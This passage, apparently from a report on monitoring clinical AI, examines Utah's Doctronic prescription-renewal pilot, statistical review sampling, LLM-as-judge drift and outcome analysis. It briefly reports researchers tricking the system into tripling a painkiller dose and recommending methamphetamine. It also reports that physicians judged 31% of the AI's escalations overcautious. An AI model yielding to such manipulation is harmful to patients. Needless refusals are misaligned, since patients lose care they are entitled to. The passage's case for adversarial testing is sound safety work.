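An investigation is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on its findings. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses for both traditional and generative AI. For each measure, the hospital specifies when to review it, who is responsible and what that person should do if it changes. The measures cover system integrity (whether the software and its connections work), performance (whether the output stays accurate) and impact (whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients).

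For the metformin software, a plan on these lines might look like this:

| Measure | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: share of requests that arrive with an eGFR | Daily | IT analyst | Below 95%, contact the laboratory and send all renewals to a clinician |
| Performance: renewals recommended against the kidney rule | Monthly and after each update | Pharmacist | Re-run stored cases and restore the old version if the new one is worse |
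| Impact: patients who run out of tablets while waiting | Every three months | Clinical lead | Revise the criteria for refusal, or withdraw the software |

Agreeing on the action beforehand avoids an argument later, when restoring the old version would inconvenience the people who just installed the new one. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is expensive for health systems with limited resources and that departments may disagree about what counts as success. A small clinic could begin with one measure under each heading.

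### Legal duties to monitor and keep logs

In Great Britain, the developer of a medical device is legally responsible for monitoring its safety after sale. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, last reviewed in September 2024, tells organisations that adopt such technology to help the developer do this. They should watch continuously for drift and assess the effect of any update the developer wants to make. In England and Wales, the DCB0160 standard legally requires such monitoring. Adopters should report concerns to the developer and to the medicines regulator through its Yellow Card system.

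The guidance also warns adopters not to assume that the developer will be fully liable for harm, because the law is still unsettled. This gives a hospital its own reason to keep good records, but the guidance does not specify what a log should contain or how long to keep it.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Prescribing software would generally count as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Under Articles 19 and 26, developers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

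Six months is too short a time to keep logs for much of the work described here. A hospital that deleted them after six months could not build a twelve-month baseline, compare this winter with the last one, or re-run cases from before an update the previous spring.

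## Expert review of sampled decisions

A query can find every renewal that broke a written rule, but it can't show whether a renewal that followed the rules was sensible. Suppose a man asks to renew apixaban, a blood thinner. The dose matches his last prescription and the drug is on the permitted list. In his conversation with the software, he mentions taking ibuprofen for his back and later says his stomach has been sore. The renewal is approved and counts like any other in the log's approval rate. But a physician who read the conversation would worry about an ulcer, because ibuprofen can cause one and apixaban makes it more likely to bleed.

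Physicians who review cases can notice when the software omitted a question, and they can judge how much harm a mistake might do. Because reading cases is slow, they usually see only a sample. Their findings depend on how the cases were chosen and on what the reviewers knew when they judged them.

### Utah's contract with Doctronic

Utah's renewal pilot with Doctronic is a useful case because the state has published both the contract and some results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* bears signatures from October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. Its review plan comes from Doctronic's own proposal and has three phases:

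1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every AI renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases (those the software passed to a physician) every quarter.

In the first two phases, reviewers assess whether each decision was clinically appropriate, whether the software took an accurate history, and how well it screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. Doctronic must report agreement rates to the state every month, separately for approvals and denials.

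The contract lists concordance among its benchmarks but doesn't set a minimum figure. According to News From The States, the state may modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Without a minimum, the two sides could disagree about whether 91% concordance meets the benchmark.

### Whether the 250 applies to each class of drug

Published accounts disagree about what the first phase of review covers. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, says the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, says the first 250 patients.

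The signed contract supports Mello's reading. It refers to "the first 250 patients" and sets no separate count for each class. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the pilot may still have adopted a class-by-class rule in practice.

The difference matters most for less common drugs. If 4% of patients renew a blood thinner, the first 250 patients include only about ten such patients. Ten renewals without a serious error are compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%. Reviewing 250 blood thinner renewals and finding no serious error would lower that limit to 1.2%.

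### What the reviewers found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months, released in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations based on the information the AI had gathered. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

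Out of every 100 requests, physicians agreed with about 66 renewals and 19 escalations. They wanted more information before another six or seven renewals and considered about nine other escalations unnecessary. The state's AI office welcomed the overcaution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

Later data are less favourable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained figures that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 (less than 26%). In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern.

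The 72% figure counts recommendations to renew and the figure of under 26% counts completed renewals, so the difference between them is not evidence of drift. A recommendation may not lead to a renewal while a physician has to authorise each one, and some patients may have abandoned their requests or failed the identity check. The 13 safety concerns are hard to interpret without knowing how many renewals the physicians reviewed. The rate is 2.2% if they reviewed 600, or 0.8% if they reviewed every case in which the AI recommended renewal and those were still 72% of requests.

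The pilot's phase is uncertain too. The state confirmed in late April that the pilot was in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's later article, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, describes the second phase as still to come, and Nonalgorithmic's summary of the October data doesn't give a phase.

### The dispute over suspending the pilot

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, and that people who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's medical history has changed after six months (The Philadelphia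 Inquirer, 2026).

Utah officials refused the medical board's call to halt the pilot. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, they replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill decision. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, but the officials' letter did not include those reviewers' overall conclusions. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) also objected that the board had conducted business outside its public meetings. Doctronic said it was following the process as designed, with physicians overseeing every prescription in the first phase and remaining involved afterwards.

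The state's argument is reasonable for the first phase if the reviews are careful, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe.

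The board's case also lacks a baseline. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the fair comparison is with ordinary renewals, which may contain many mistakes, but neither the board nor the state has provided an error rate for those. The lack of a baseline also weakens co-founder Adam Oskowitz's claim to Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which would require a comparison with human doctors' renewals.

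Doctronic's best-known figure, agreement with doctors in more than 99% of cases, comes from urgent-care visits rather than renewals. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce had cited the figure and that critics said the finding wasn't peer-reviewed. The contract describes a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, whose authors include the company's founders. The AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The diagnoses therefore differed in about 95 visits, and in at least 91 of those the plans still counted as aligned. Either most of the differing diagnoses called for similar treatment or the study defined alignment loosely.

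Outside scrutiny has increased since the spring. The state's AI office told Reason that it was exploring a role for third-party auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). Stevens (2026) reported on further pilots in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Nonalgorithmic says the state was relying on ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor, for Doctronic's own data.

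### Agreement based on a history the AI collected

In Utah, the software interviews the patient, and the physician then uses that interview to review the decision. If the software never asks about stomach pain, the physician may have no way of knowing about it. Both will approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement.

The 91% therefore measures whether physicians would make the same decision from the same information, not whether that information was right or complete. Suppose 30 of 1,000 renewals are unsafe because of blood test results that neither the software nor the reviewers can see. Even excellent reviewers could agree with all 30.

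Laboratory tests are the clearest example. The contract requires the software to ask patients whether they have completed the appropriate tests, but a patient can truthfully answer "yes" without knowing that the result was bad. Nonalgorithmic quotes a critique in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who found no evidence in the public materials that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Physicians asked for more information in 9% of renewals, which suggests that some reviewers noticed that information was missing.

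When considering whether to require access to the patient's health record, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its May memorandum that clinicians who renew prescriptions in the ordinary way may also have incomplete records. This comparison is relevant to what standard the software should meet, but it doesn't make concordance a better measure of safety.

The state could check directly by taking perhaps 100 renewals at random, obtaining the patients' full records, and having a second physician telephone each patient to take a fresh history. If that physician would have refused 3 of the 100 because of something missing from the AI's interview, the state could estimate the rate of errors that ordinary review can't find at 3%. The estimate would be rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

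### How much a sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers read n cases chosen at random and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

The bound is about 1.2% with 250 cases and 0.3% with 1,000. The table also shows how often a sample would contain no errors if 1% of renewals were wrong.

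| Cases reviewed | Upper bound if reviewers find no errors | Chance of missing every error if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 60% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Less than 0.01% |

At an error rate of 1.2%, a service that issues 10,000 renewals a year would make 120 serious errors annually. A single error among the 250 cases would raise the upper bound to about 1.9%.

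In the second phase, the contract requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If that means about 100 cases, finding no errors would leave an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, ten times as high as under the contract.

In the third phase, the contract sets reviews at 5–10% of renewals, so the number of reviews depends on volume. Reviewing 50 cases a month at that rate would require 500 to 1,000 renewals a month. The AI completed fewer than 600 in nine months, or fewer than 67 a month, which would give a monthly sample of at most seven. If 1% of renewals were wrong, a sample of seven would contain no errors 93% of the time. At that volume, the physicians could review every renewal.

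Small samples are also poor at detecting drift. In a monthly sample of 50, a concordance rate of 91% has a standard error of four percentage points, so the lower limit of a control chart would be about 79%. Concordance could fall to 85% and stay there for many months without a signal. A CUSUM would help, as it does for acceptance rates, and so would reviewing more cases.

These calculations assume that reviewers catch every error they see. If they catch only 70%, finding no errors in a sample of 250 cases leaves an upper bound of about 1.7% on the error rate. The calculations also assume that cases are independent, but Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back for a second or third prescription. Three renewals for the same patient may all rest on the same mistaken history, so a reviewer learns less from them than from renewals for three different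 patients.

A bound applies only to the software and patients that produced the sample. The first 250 patients of a new service may be younger or more comfortable with technology than later ones. If the company updates its model after the 250th patient, the clean record applies only to the old version.

### Random and triggered samples

A random sample gives every renewal a known chance of selection, so reviewers can use it to estimate the overall error rate. A triggered sample consists of cases flagged as suspicious, for example by a complaint or a pharmacist's query. Reviewers find more errors in it for the same effort, but its error rate is a poor guide to the rate in the rest of the service.

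Suppose a service issues 1,000 renewals in a month. Triggers flag 40 of them, and reviewers find errors in ten. The reviewers also check a random sample of 60 from the other 960 and find one error. Each renewal in the sample represents 16 renewals, so the estimated total is 10 + 16 = 26 errors, or 2.6%. Neither the 25% error rate in the flagged group nor the 1.7% rate in the random sample applies to the whole service. The estimate is imprecise, because one more or one fewer error in the random sample would change it by 1.6 percentage points.

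Detecting drift requires the random part of the sample. If the company adds a trigger for kidney disease in June, reviewers will probably find more errors that month even if the software hasn't changed. The random part avoids this problem as long as it is always chosen the same way.

Doctronic's contract lets pharmacists and patients escalate a case to a physician, and has physicians study escalated cases every quarter. It also provides for a monthly review of 5–10% of cases but doesn't require them to be chosen at random, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the third phase will use random sampling. If staff chose the cases themselves, they could favour easy ones without meaning to.

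Some failures are unlikely to turn up in either sample. Axios reports that security researchers tricked the system behind the refill service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. A random sample of typical users' requests can't show how the system responds to someone trying to deceive it, so testing it with deliberate attacks is still necessary.

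### Reviewing without seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation to renew before making a decision may look for reasons to agree, which is automation bias. Suppose the AI recommends 100 renewals and 10 are wrong. Suppose also that physicians who decide before seeing its answer reject eight of the 10, while physicians who see the answer first reject only four. If neither group rejects any sound renewals, concordance is 92% in the first group and 96% in the second, so the software looks better when reviewers miss more of its errors.

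The remedy is blinding, which means hiding information that could sway the reviewer. The physician reads the patient's history and records a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. This also works when a patient is waiting for the prescription, since the physician can still change the decision after seeing the AI's reasons. The log should keep both the first and final decisions. Doctronic's contract requires physicians to review decisions but does not specify the order in which they see the patient's history and the AI's recommendation.

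Blinding is harder with escalated cases. Physicians who know that the AI escalated a case may look for a problem or dismiss the escalation as unnecessary. Putting renewals and escalations into one unmarked queue avoids this. The reviewers should not know the software version either, because someone who has heard that an update fixed the kidney rule may judge later cases more leniently.

A long series of questions about bleeding may still show the reviewer which risk the software was checking for. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the reviewer a plain summary of the patient's answers instead, but then they have to trust whoever wrote the summary.

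### Agreement between reviewers

If two physicians disagree about a case, the AI can't agree with both, so the reported agreement rate can depend on how their verdicts are combined. Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic, compared with the state's figure of 91% in May.

The measured rate of agreement with the AI can depend heavily on how agreement is counted. Suppose two physicians review the same 100 AI renewals, and each approves 91 and rejects nine. They both reject three of the same renewals, and each rejects six that the other approves. The agreement rate is 97% if one approval is enough, 85% if both physicians must approve, and 91% for each physician separately.

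The two physicians agree with each other on 88 of the 100 renewals, 85 approvals and three rejections. That sounds high, but two people who each approve 91% of cases at random would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.836, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these physicians agree only weakly on what makes a renewal unsafe.

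Kappa can also be calculated for the AI and the physicians in the May data, if we count requests for more information as refusals and overcautious escalations as cases the physician would have renewed. Observed agreement is then 85%, chance agreement is 61%, and kappa is about 0.61. This is better than in the hypothetical example, but the published figures do not show that the physicians decided before they saw the AI's answer.

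When nearly every case is a straightforward approval, a few disagreements can push kappa close to zero, so the full counts are worth reporting, especially the number of cases both reviewers rejected. A third physician can settle disagreements, preferably without knowing how the first two voted.

Reviewers may also disagree about severity. The state's AI office says Doctronic used a published framework to grade its disagreements with clinicians, and that the grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These grades came from the company's own analyses, so it would be a stronger test if outside physicians graded the same cases without seeing the company's ratings.

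### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as predictable after learning that it happened. A physician who knows that a man on apixaban was later admitted with a bleeding ulcer will probably find his earlier sore stomach alarming, though the same physician might have passed over it in a routine review. Knowing that a patient came to no harm can instead make a careless renewal look acceptable.

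Knowing the outcome can bias reviewers, especially in triggered samples, where a bad outcome is often the trigger. Reviewers should see only what was available when the software made its decision, which requires a log with reliable times. Mixing the harmful cases with similar ones that ended well also helps. If 20 patients on apixaban had a bleed, the team could add 40 similar patients who didn't, remove the outcomes, and ask the reviewers to judge all 60 renewals. If they object to half the renewals in each group, the renewals that preceded a bleed were no worse than the others by that standard.

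### Changes in reviewers' standards

Reviewers' standards can also drift. They may become stricter after a widely reported overdose, or start to skim after months of sound renewals. New reviewers bring their own habits, so a change in the panel can be mistaken for drift in the AI.

The simplest way to check whether reviewers' standards have changed is to mix old cases into the new ones without marking them. Suppose the panel agreed with 91% of 200 renewals in the spring and 85% of 200 new renewals in the autumn. When it re-read the spring cases in the autumn, it agreed with only 86% of them. Those cases hadn't changed, so stricter reviewing accounts for about five of the six points. The remaining point could come from changes in the software or the patients, but a difference that small is well within chance.

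A reviewer might remember a case they have already judged, so it is safer to give each old case to a different panel member or to wait several months before reusing it. The old cases also need to include enough difficult decisions, because even a careless reviewer will approve an obvious renewal.

A stricter standard is sometimes correct because a new guideline calls for one, as in the earlier blood-pressure example. The panel should record the date it adopted the guideline and judge a set of cases under both the old and new standards so that the two periods remain comparable.

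### Language models as reviewers

Doctronic's contract provides for an "LLM as a judge" to review every patient interaction. The judge, a second language model, receives the conversation and a list of criteria, such as whether the first model asked about side effects, and returns a verdict. It can read thousands of conversations overnight, while physicians may read only 5% of them.

The judge reads the same history as the physician, so it is not an independent source of facts. If the patient never mentioned a failing kidney, the judge will miss it too. If the judge and the renewal system use the same underlying model, they may also make the same mistakes.

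Most of what a judge flags may be harmless when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 renewals are wrong. The judge flags 80% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. That makes 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so only about one flag in seven is a real error. The flag rate is 5.8%, nearly six times the true error rate of 1%. If the team knows how accurate the judge is, it can correct for this:

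true error rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

With the unrounded flag rate of 5.75%, this gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.01, or 1%.

The correction fails if the judge changes. Suppose the vendor updates the judge's model and it flags 7% of sound renewals instead of 5%. The overall flag rate rises to 7.7%, although the renewal system is as good as before. If the team still uses the old false-flag rate, the formula gives an error rate of 3.6%, and the renewal system's error rate would seem to have more than tripled.

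The team can tell the two apart by running the judge every month on a fixed archive of conversations that physicians have already assessed.

| Flag rate on the archive | Flag rate on new conversations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Higher | The renewal system or its patients have changed |
| Higher | Higher by about the same amount | The judge has become stricter |
| Higher | Unchanged | The judge is stricter, and the new conversations may contain fewer problems |
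| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of change in either |

The team should also compare individual verdicts, since a judge could start flagging different conversations while its overall rate stays the same. When the team replaces the judge on purpose, it can run the old and new ones side by side for a month. It should do the same with the old and new criteria when it edits them.

An archive can't show how the judge handles kinds of error that didn't exist when physicians assembled it. Physicians therefore need to read some of the conversations that the judge has passed as well as those it has flagged. In the example, the judge passes about 942 renewals, of which two are wrong, and a random sample of 50 would include at least one of the two only about 10% of the time. The team can get a faster answer by taking 100 sound conversations, adding a dangerous detail to each (a recent stomach bleed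 in a patient on apixaban, for instance), and counting how many the judge catches.

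## Linking logged decisions to patient outcomes

A patient can end up in hospital even when physicians agree that a renewal was sensible. To find out whether the software's advice helps patients, a quality team has to link the log to later events such as admissions, bleeds and deaths. Simply comparing patients whose clinicians accepted the advice with patients whose clinicians overrode it can be badly misleading, because clinicians' reasons for accepting or overriding often affect the outcome too.

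### Why good advice can look harmful

Suppose a tool recommends a lower dose for 1,000 patients at high risk of an adverse event and 1,000 at low risk. Following the advice cuts the event rate from 20% to 15% in the high-risk group and from 4% to 3% in the low-risk group. Clinicians worry more about high-risk patients, so they accept the advice for 80% of them but for only 20% of low-risk patients.

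| Patients | Accepted | Events after acceptance | Overridden | Events after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Low-risk | 200 | 6 (3%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 126 (12.6%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

The advice lowered the risk by a quarter in both groups, but the overall event rate is 12.6% after acceptance and 7.2% after an override. A manager who saw only these overall rates in the bottom row might switch the tool off. The rates are misleading because of confounding by indication, in which the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome.

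Standardising fixes the problem here, as it did for acceptance rates. Half of all patients are high-risk, so the event rate would have been 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 3% = 9% if clinicians had accepted the advice for everyone, and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% if they had overridden it for everyone.

Some of the distortion remains if clinicians also accept advice more often for patients who look frail and nobody records their frailty. If doctors override advice to start a cholesterol drug for patients who are dying of cancer, the deaths that follow will instead make the advice look better than it is.

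Analysts can't measure a factor that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. The E-value does this for a risk ratio RR greater than 1:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, RR is 12 / 9 = 1.33 and E is 2. A hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least about 2 with both the clinician's response and the adverse event, after adjustment for the recorded risk group, to account for the whole benefit. Frailty could plausibly be that strongly associated with both, so a careful analyst would not be very confident in the 9% and 12%.

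### When follow-up starts

Immortal time bias comes from the way an analyst sorts patients into groups. Suppose a tool gives useless advice for 1,000 patients. In every 30-day period, 10% of the patients not yet admitted to hospital are admitted. On day 30, clinicians act on the advice for half of the patients who have still not been admitted.

By then, 100 patients have been admitted to hospital and 900 have not. Clinicians act on the advice for 450 of the 900. In the second month, 45 of these patients are admitted, as are 45 of the other 450. An analyst who counts from the day of the recommendation finds 45 admissions among the 450 accepted patients (10%) and 145 among the other 550 (26%), so the advice seems to cut admissions by more than half even though it has no effect.

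The first 30 days are "immortal" for the accepted group because patients could join it only if they had no admission during that time. Counting admissions from day 30 in both groups gives 10% in each, but the result then applies only to patients who stayed out of hospital for the first month. A shorter response window also reduces the bias, though even 48 hours can distort the comparison in intensive care, where some patients die before anyone has time to act.

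Such mistakes are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, 70% of which had at least one bias that the investigators introduced through the design.

### Outcomes recorded elsewhere or never

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are admitted to hospital after their clinicians accept advice, and 100 of another 1,000 are admitted after their clinicians override it. Most of the overrides come from a clinic near the county border, where many patients use a different hospital, so the team's own records contain 90 of the admissions after acceptance but only 60 of those after an override. Accepting advice then appears to raise the admission rate from 6% to 9%, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. The team can correct this by linking the log to regional or national records,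 or to insurance claims, which follow patients from one hospital to another.

Some outcomes don't appear in any record. A patient who feels well may skip the follow-up blood test, and a patient who dies at home will never have it. Statisticians call such results "missing not at random" because the chance of having a result depends on what it would have been. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) deals with this problem in evaluating treatment policies. Any solution that uses only the recorded results requires further assumptions. A team can learn more by telephoning a random sample of the patients who have no result.

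The treatment record may also be wrong. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) points out that late charting, documentation mistakes or coding practices can make intensive care records differ from the treatment a patient received. Outpatient logs have a similar problem because they don't show whether patients take their tablets.

Even perfect records show each patient's outcome only under the treatment that patient received. If a clinician halves a man's metformin and he stays well, analysts can only estimate how he would have done on the full dose by looking at similar patients who stayed on it. If clinicians accept every warning about daily methotrexate, no patients who trigger the warning go on to take the daily dose, so the outcome data cannot show how much harm the warnings prevent.

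### Improvement after a bad month

Teams often act when the figures look worst, and the figures then tend to improve whatever the team does, because of regression to the mean. Suppose a health system has 50 clinics, and each averages 20 adverse drug events a month. By chance alone, the worst clinic each month will report about 30. The system sends a trainer there, and the next month the clinic reports 21. The training looks like a success, but the expected number was 20 with or without it.

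A control chart makes this mistake more likely because it draws attention to extreme months. After a false alarm, almost any response will appear to work. To guard against this, the team can leave the bad month out of the "before" period and compare the later months with the long-run baseline. It can also look at other clinics that had an equally bad month but did not intervene. If their figures also fell from 30 to 20, the drop is not evidence that the training worked.

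### When treatment makes a correct prediction look wrong

Some tools recommend treatment because they predict a bad outcome without it. Suppose software correctly predicts a 40% risk of nausea after surgery for each of 100 patients. Anaesthetists give all of them a drug that halves the risk, and 20 patients feel sick. The software appears to have predicted twice as many cases as occurred. A team that lowered the predictions to match would leave future patients untreated, and developers could cause the same problem by retraining a model on such outcomes.

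Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose monitoring only patients who received standard care without extra treatment. These patients' outcomes are still a fair test of the prediction, but the mix of patients in this group changes as clinicians come to trust the software.

For example, suppose 500 patients have a predicted risk of 40% and another 500 have a predicted risk of 5%, and both predictions are right. At first, clinicians treat 20% of the high-risk patients. That leaves 400 high-risk and 500 low-risk patients untreated, with 185 events among these 900 patients (20.6%). A year later, clinicians treat 80% of the high-risk patients, which leaves 600 patients untreated, with 65 events (10.8%). The event rate among untreated patients has nearly halved, although the software is as accurate as before. Feng and colleagues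 therefore compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. In the example, the event rate among untreated high-risk patients is 40% in both years.

The method is valid under either of two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the clinician's decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have fared without treatment. This assumption fails if clinicians notice warning signs that are missing from the software's data and treat the sickest patients.

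The other assumption allows for such signs as long as their effect stays constant. Suppose doctors always treat the sickest patients in the 40% group, so only 30% of the untreated ones have an event. If this figure later rises to 40%, the whole group's risk has risen by the same ten points, from 40% to 50%, because the bias is the same at both times.

The monitoring uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM). In its simplest form, each untreated patient contributes the actual outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none) minus the expected probability from a model fitted only to earlier patients. If the expected probability is 30%, an event adds 0.7 and no event subtracts 0.3. After each patient, the method sums the contributions from each possible starting date for the change and keeps the total furthest from zero.

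The method sets the control limit by simulating many series of outcomes for the same patients, as if nothing had changed. It places the limit so that only a chosen share of the simulated series would have crossed it by that date. Because the simulations use the patients who were left untreated, a shift towards low-risk patients doesn't cause an alarm by itself.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on past data from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting, froze it and began monitoring from mid-December 2019. The chart signalled in late 2020, and its shape suggested that the change had begun in May. They could not tell whether the cause was a new policy on anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic or the effects of the virus on patients' health. They had set the chart to give a false alarm 20% of the time, so the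 signal is only moderately strong evidence of a change.

Heavy reliance on the software can delay detection. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model got worse mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later because few of them remained untreated. The method also assumes that outcomes arrive immediately and that treatment is clearly either given or not. That second assumption rarely holds for dose recommendations, which a clinician can follow in part. Randomly withholding recommendations for some patients would provide better data, where that is ethical.

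### Emulating a trial that nobody ran

Many of these mistakes come from analysing a log without first deciding what question it should answer. In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as they can with existing data. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* lists the parts of the protocol they have to specify. For advice to reduce metformin, they might look like this:

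| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Emulation from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults whose software advises a lower dose for the first time | The same patients, identified from the log |
| Treatment strategies | Reduce the dose within seven days, or continue it | The same, according to orders and dispensing records |
| Assignment | Random | The clinician's decision, with adjustment for kidney function, age, other illnesses and clinic |
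| Follow-up | From assignment to day 90 | From the recommendation to day 90, for both strategies |
| Outcome | Any hospital admission | Any admission in linked regional records |
| Comparison | Risk if everyone reduces the dose against risk if everyone continues | The same |
| Analysis | Difference in 90-day risk | The same, after weighting |

A patient admitted on day 3 of the seven-day window, before anyone has changed the dose, fits both strategies. Putting this patient in the "continue" group would bring back immortal time bias. One solution is to enter a copy of each patient in both groups and remove a copy when the patient's treatment no longer fits that group's strategy. The analyst then gives extra weight to the remaining copies of similar patients to make up for those removed.

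Target trial emulation prevents design mistakes but does not replace randomisation. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 106 emulations, almost all of drug trials, with the trials they imitated. The correlation between the two sets of results was moderate (0.58), but it was 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation followed the trial's design more closely. Emulations based on insurance claims tended to underestimate treatment effects, and Wang and colleagues recommend linking several sources of data.

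These figures may be too optimistic for a prescribing log. Most of the emulations compared one active drug with another, and doctors often choose between two drugs for reasons that have little to do with how sick the patient is. A clinician who overrides a recommendation, by contrast, has decided that it doesn't fit this particular patient. Only 17 of the 49 studies behind the comparison had publicly registered a protocol, so some researchers could have adjusted their analysis after seeing the trial's result. A hospital evaluating its own software usually has no trial result to check against.

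### Estimating how a different rule would have performed

A hospital may want to know what would happen under a rule that nobody has used, such as following the software's advice for high-risk patients only. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a different decision rule would have performed, using data gathered under the rule actually followed. The usual starting point is inverse-probability weighting:

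V(π) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × yᵢ

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

yᵢ is the outcome for patient i, xᵢ is what the log records about the patient, and aᵢ is the clinician's action. The new rule would have chosen that action with probability π, and clinicians chose it with probability μ. A patient therefore gets a large weight when clinicians were unlikely to choose the treatment the patient received but the new rule would have been likely to choose it.

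In the acceptance example, under a rule of always following the advice, a high-risk patient whose clinician accepted has a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and a low-risk patient whose clinician accepted has 1 / 0.2 = 5. Patients whose clinicians overrode the advice have a weight of zero. The weighted number of events is 120 × 1.25 + 6 × 5 = 180 among 2,000 patients, or 9%, the same as the standardised rate. For the rule of following the advice only for high-risk patients, the estimate is (120 × 1.25 + 32 × 1.25) / 2,000 = 9.5%.

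Clinicians' probabilities usually have to be estimated, and an error in them affects the result. If an analyst assumes that clinicians accept advice half the time for everybody, all the accepted patients get a weight of 2 and the estimate returns to the misleading 12.6%. Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, m, which predicts the outcome from the patient's characteristics and the action:

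V(π) = (1/n) × Σ [m(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ × (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

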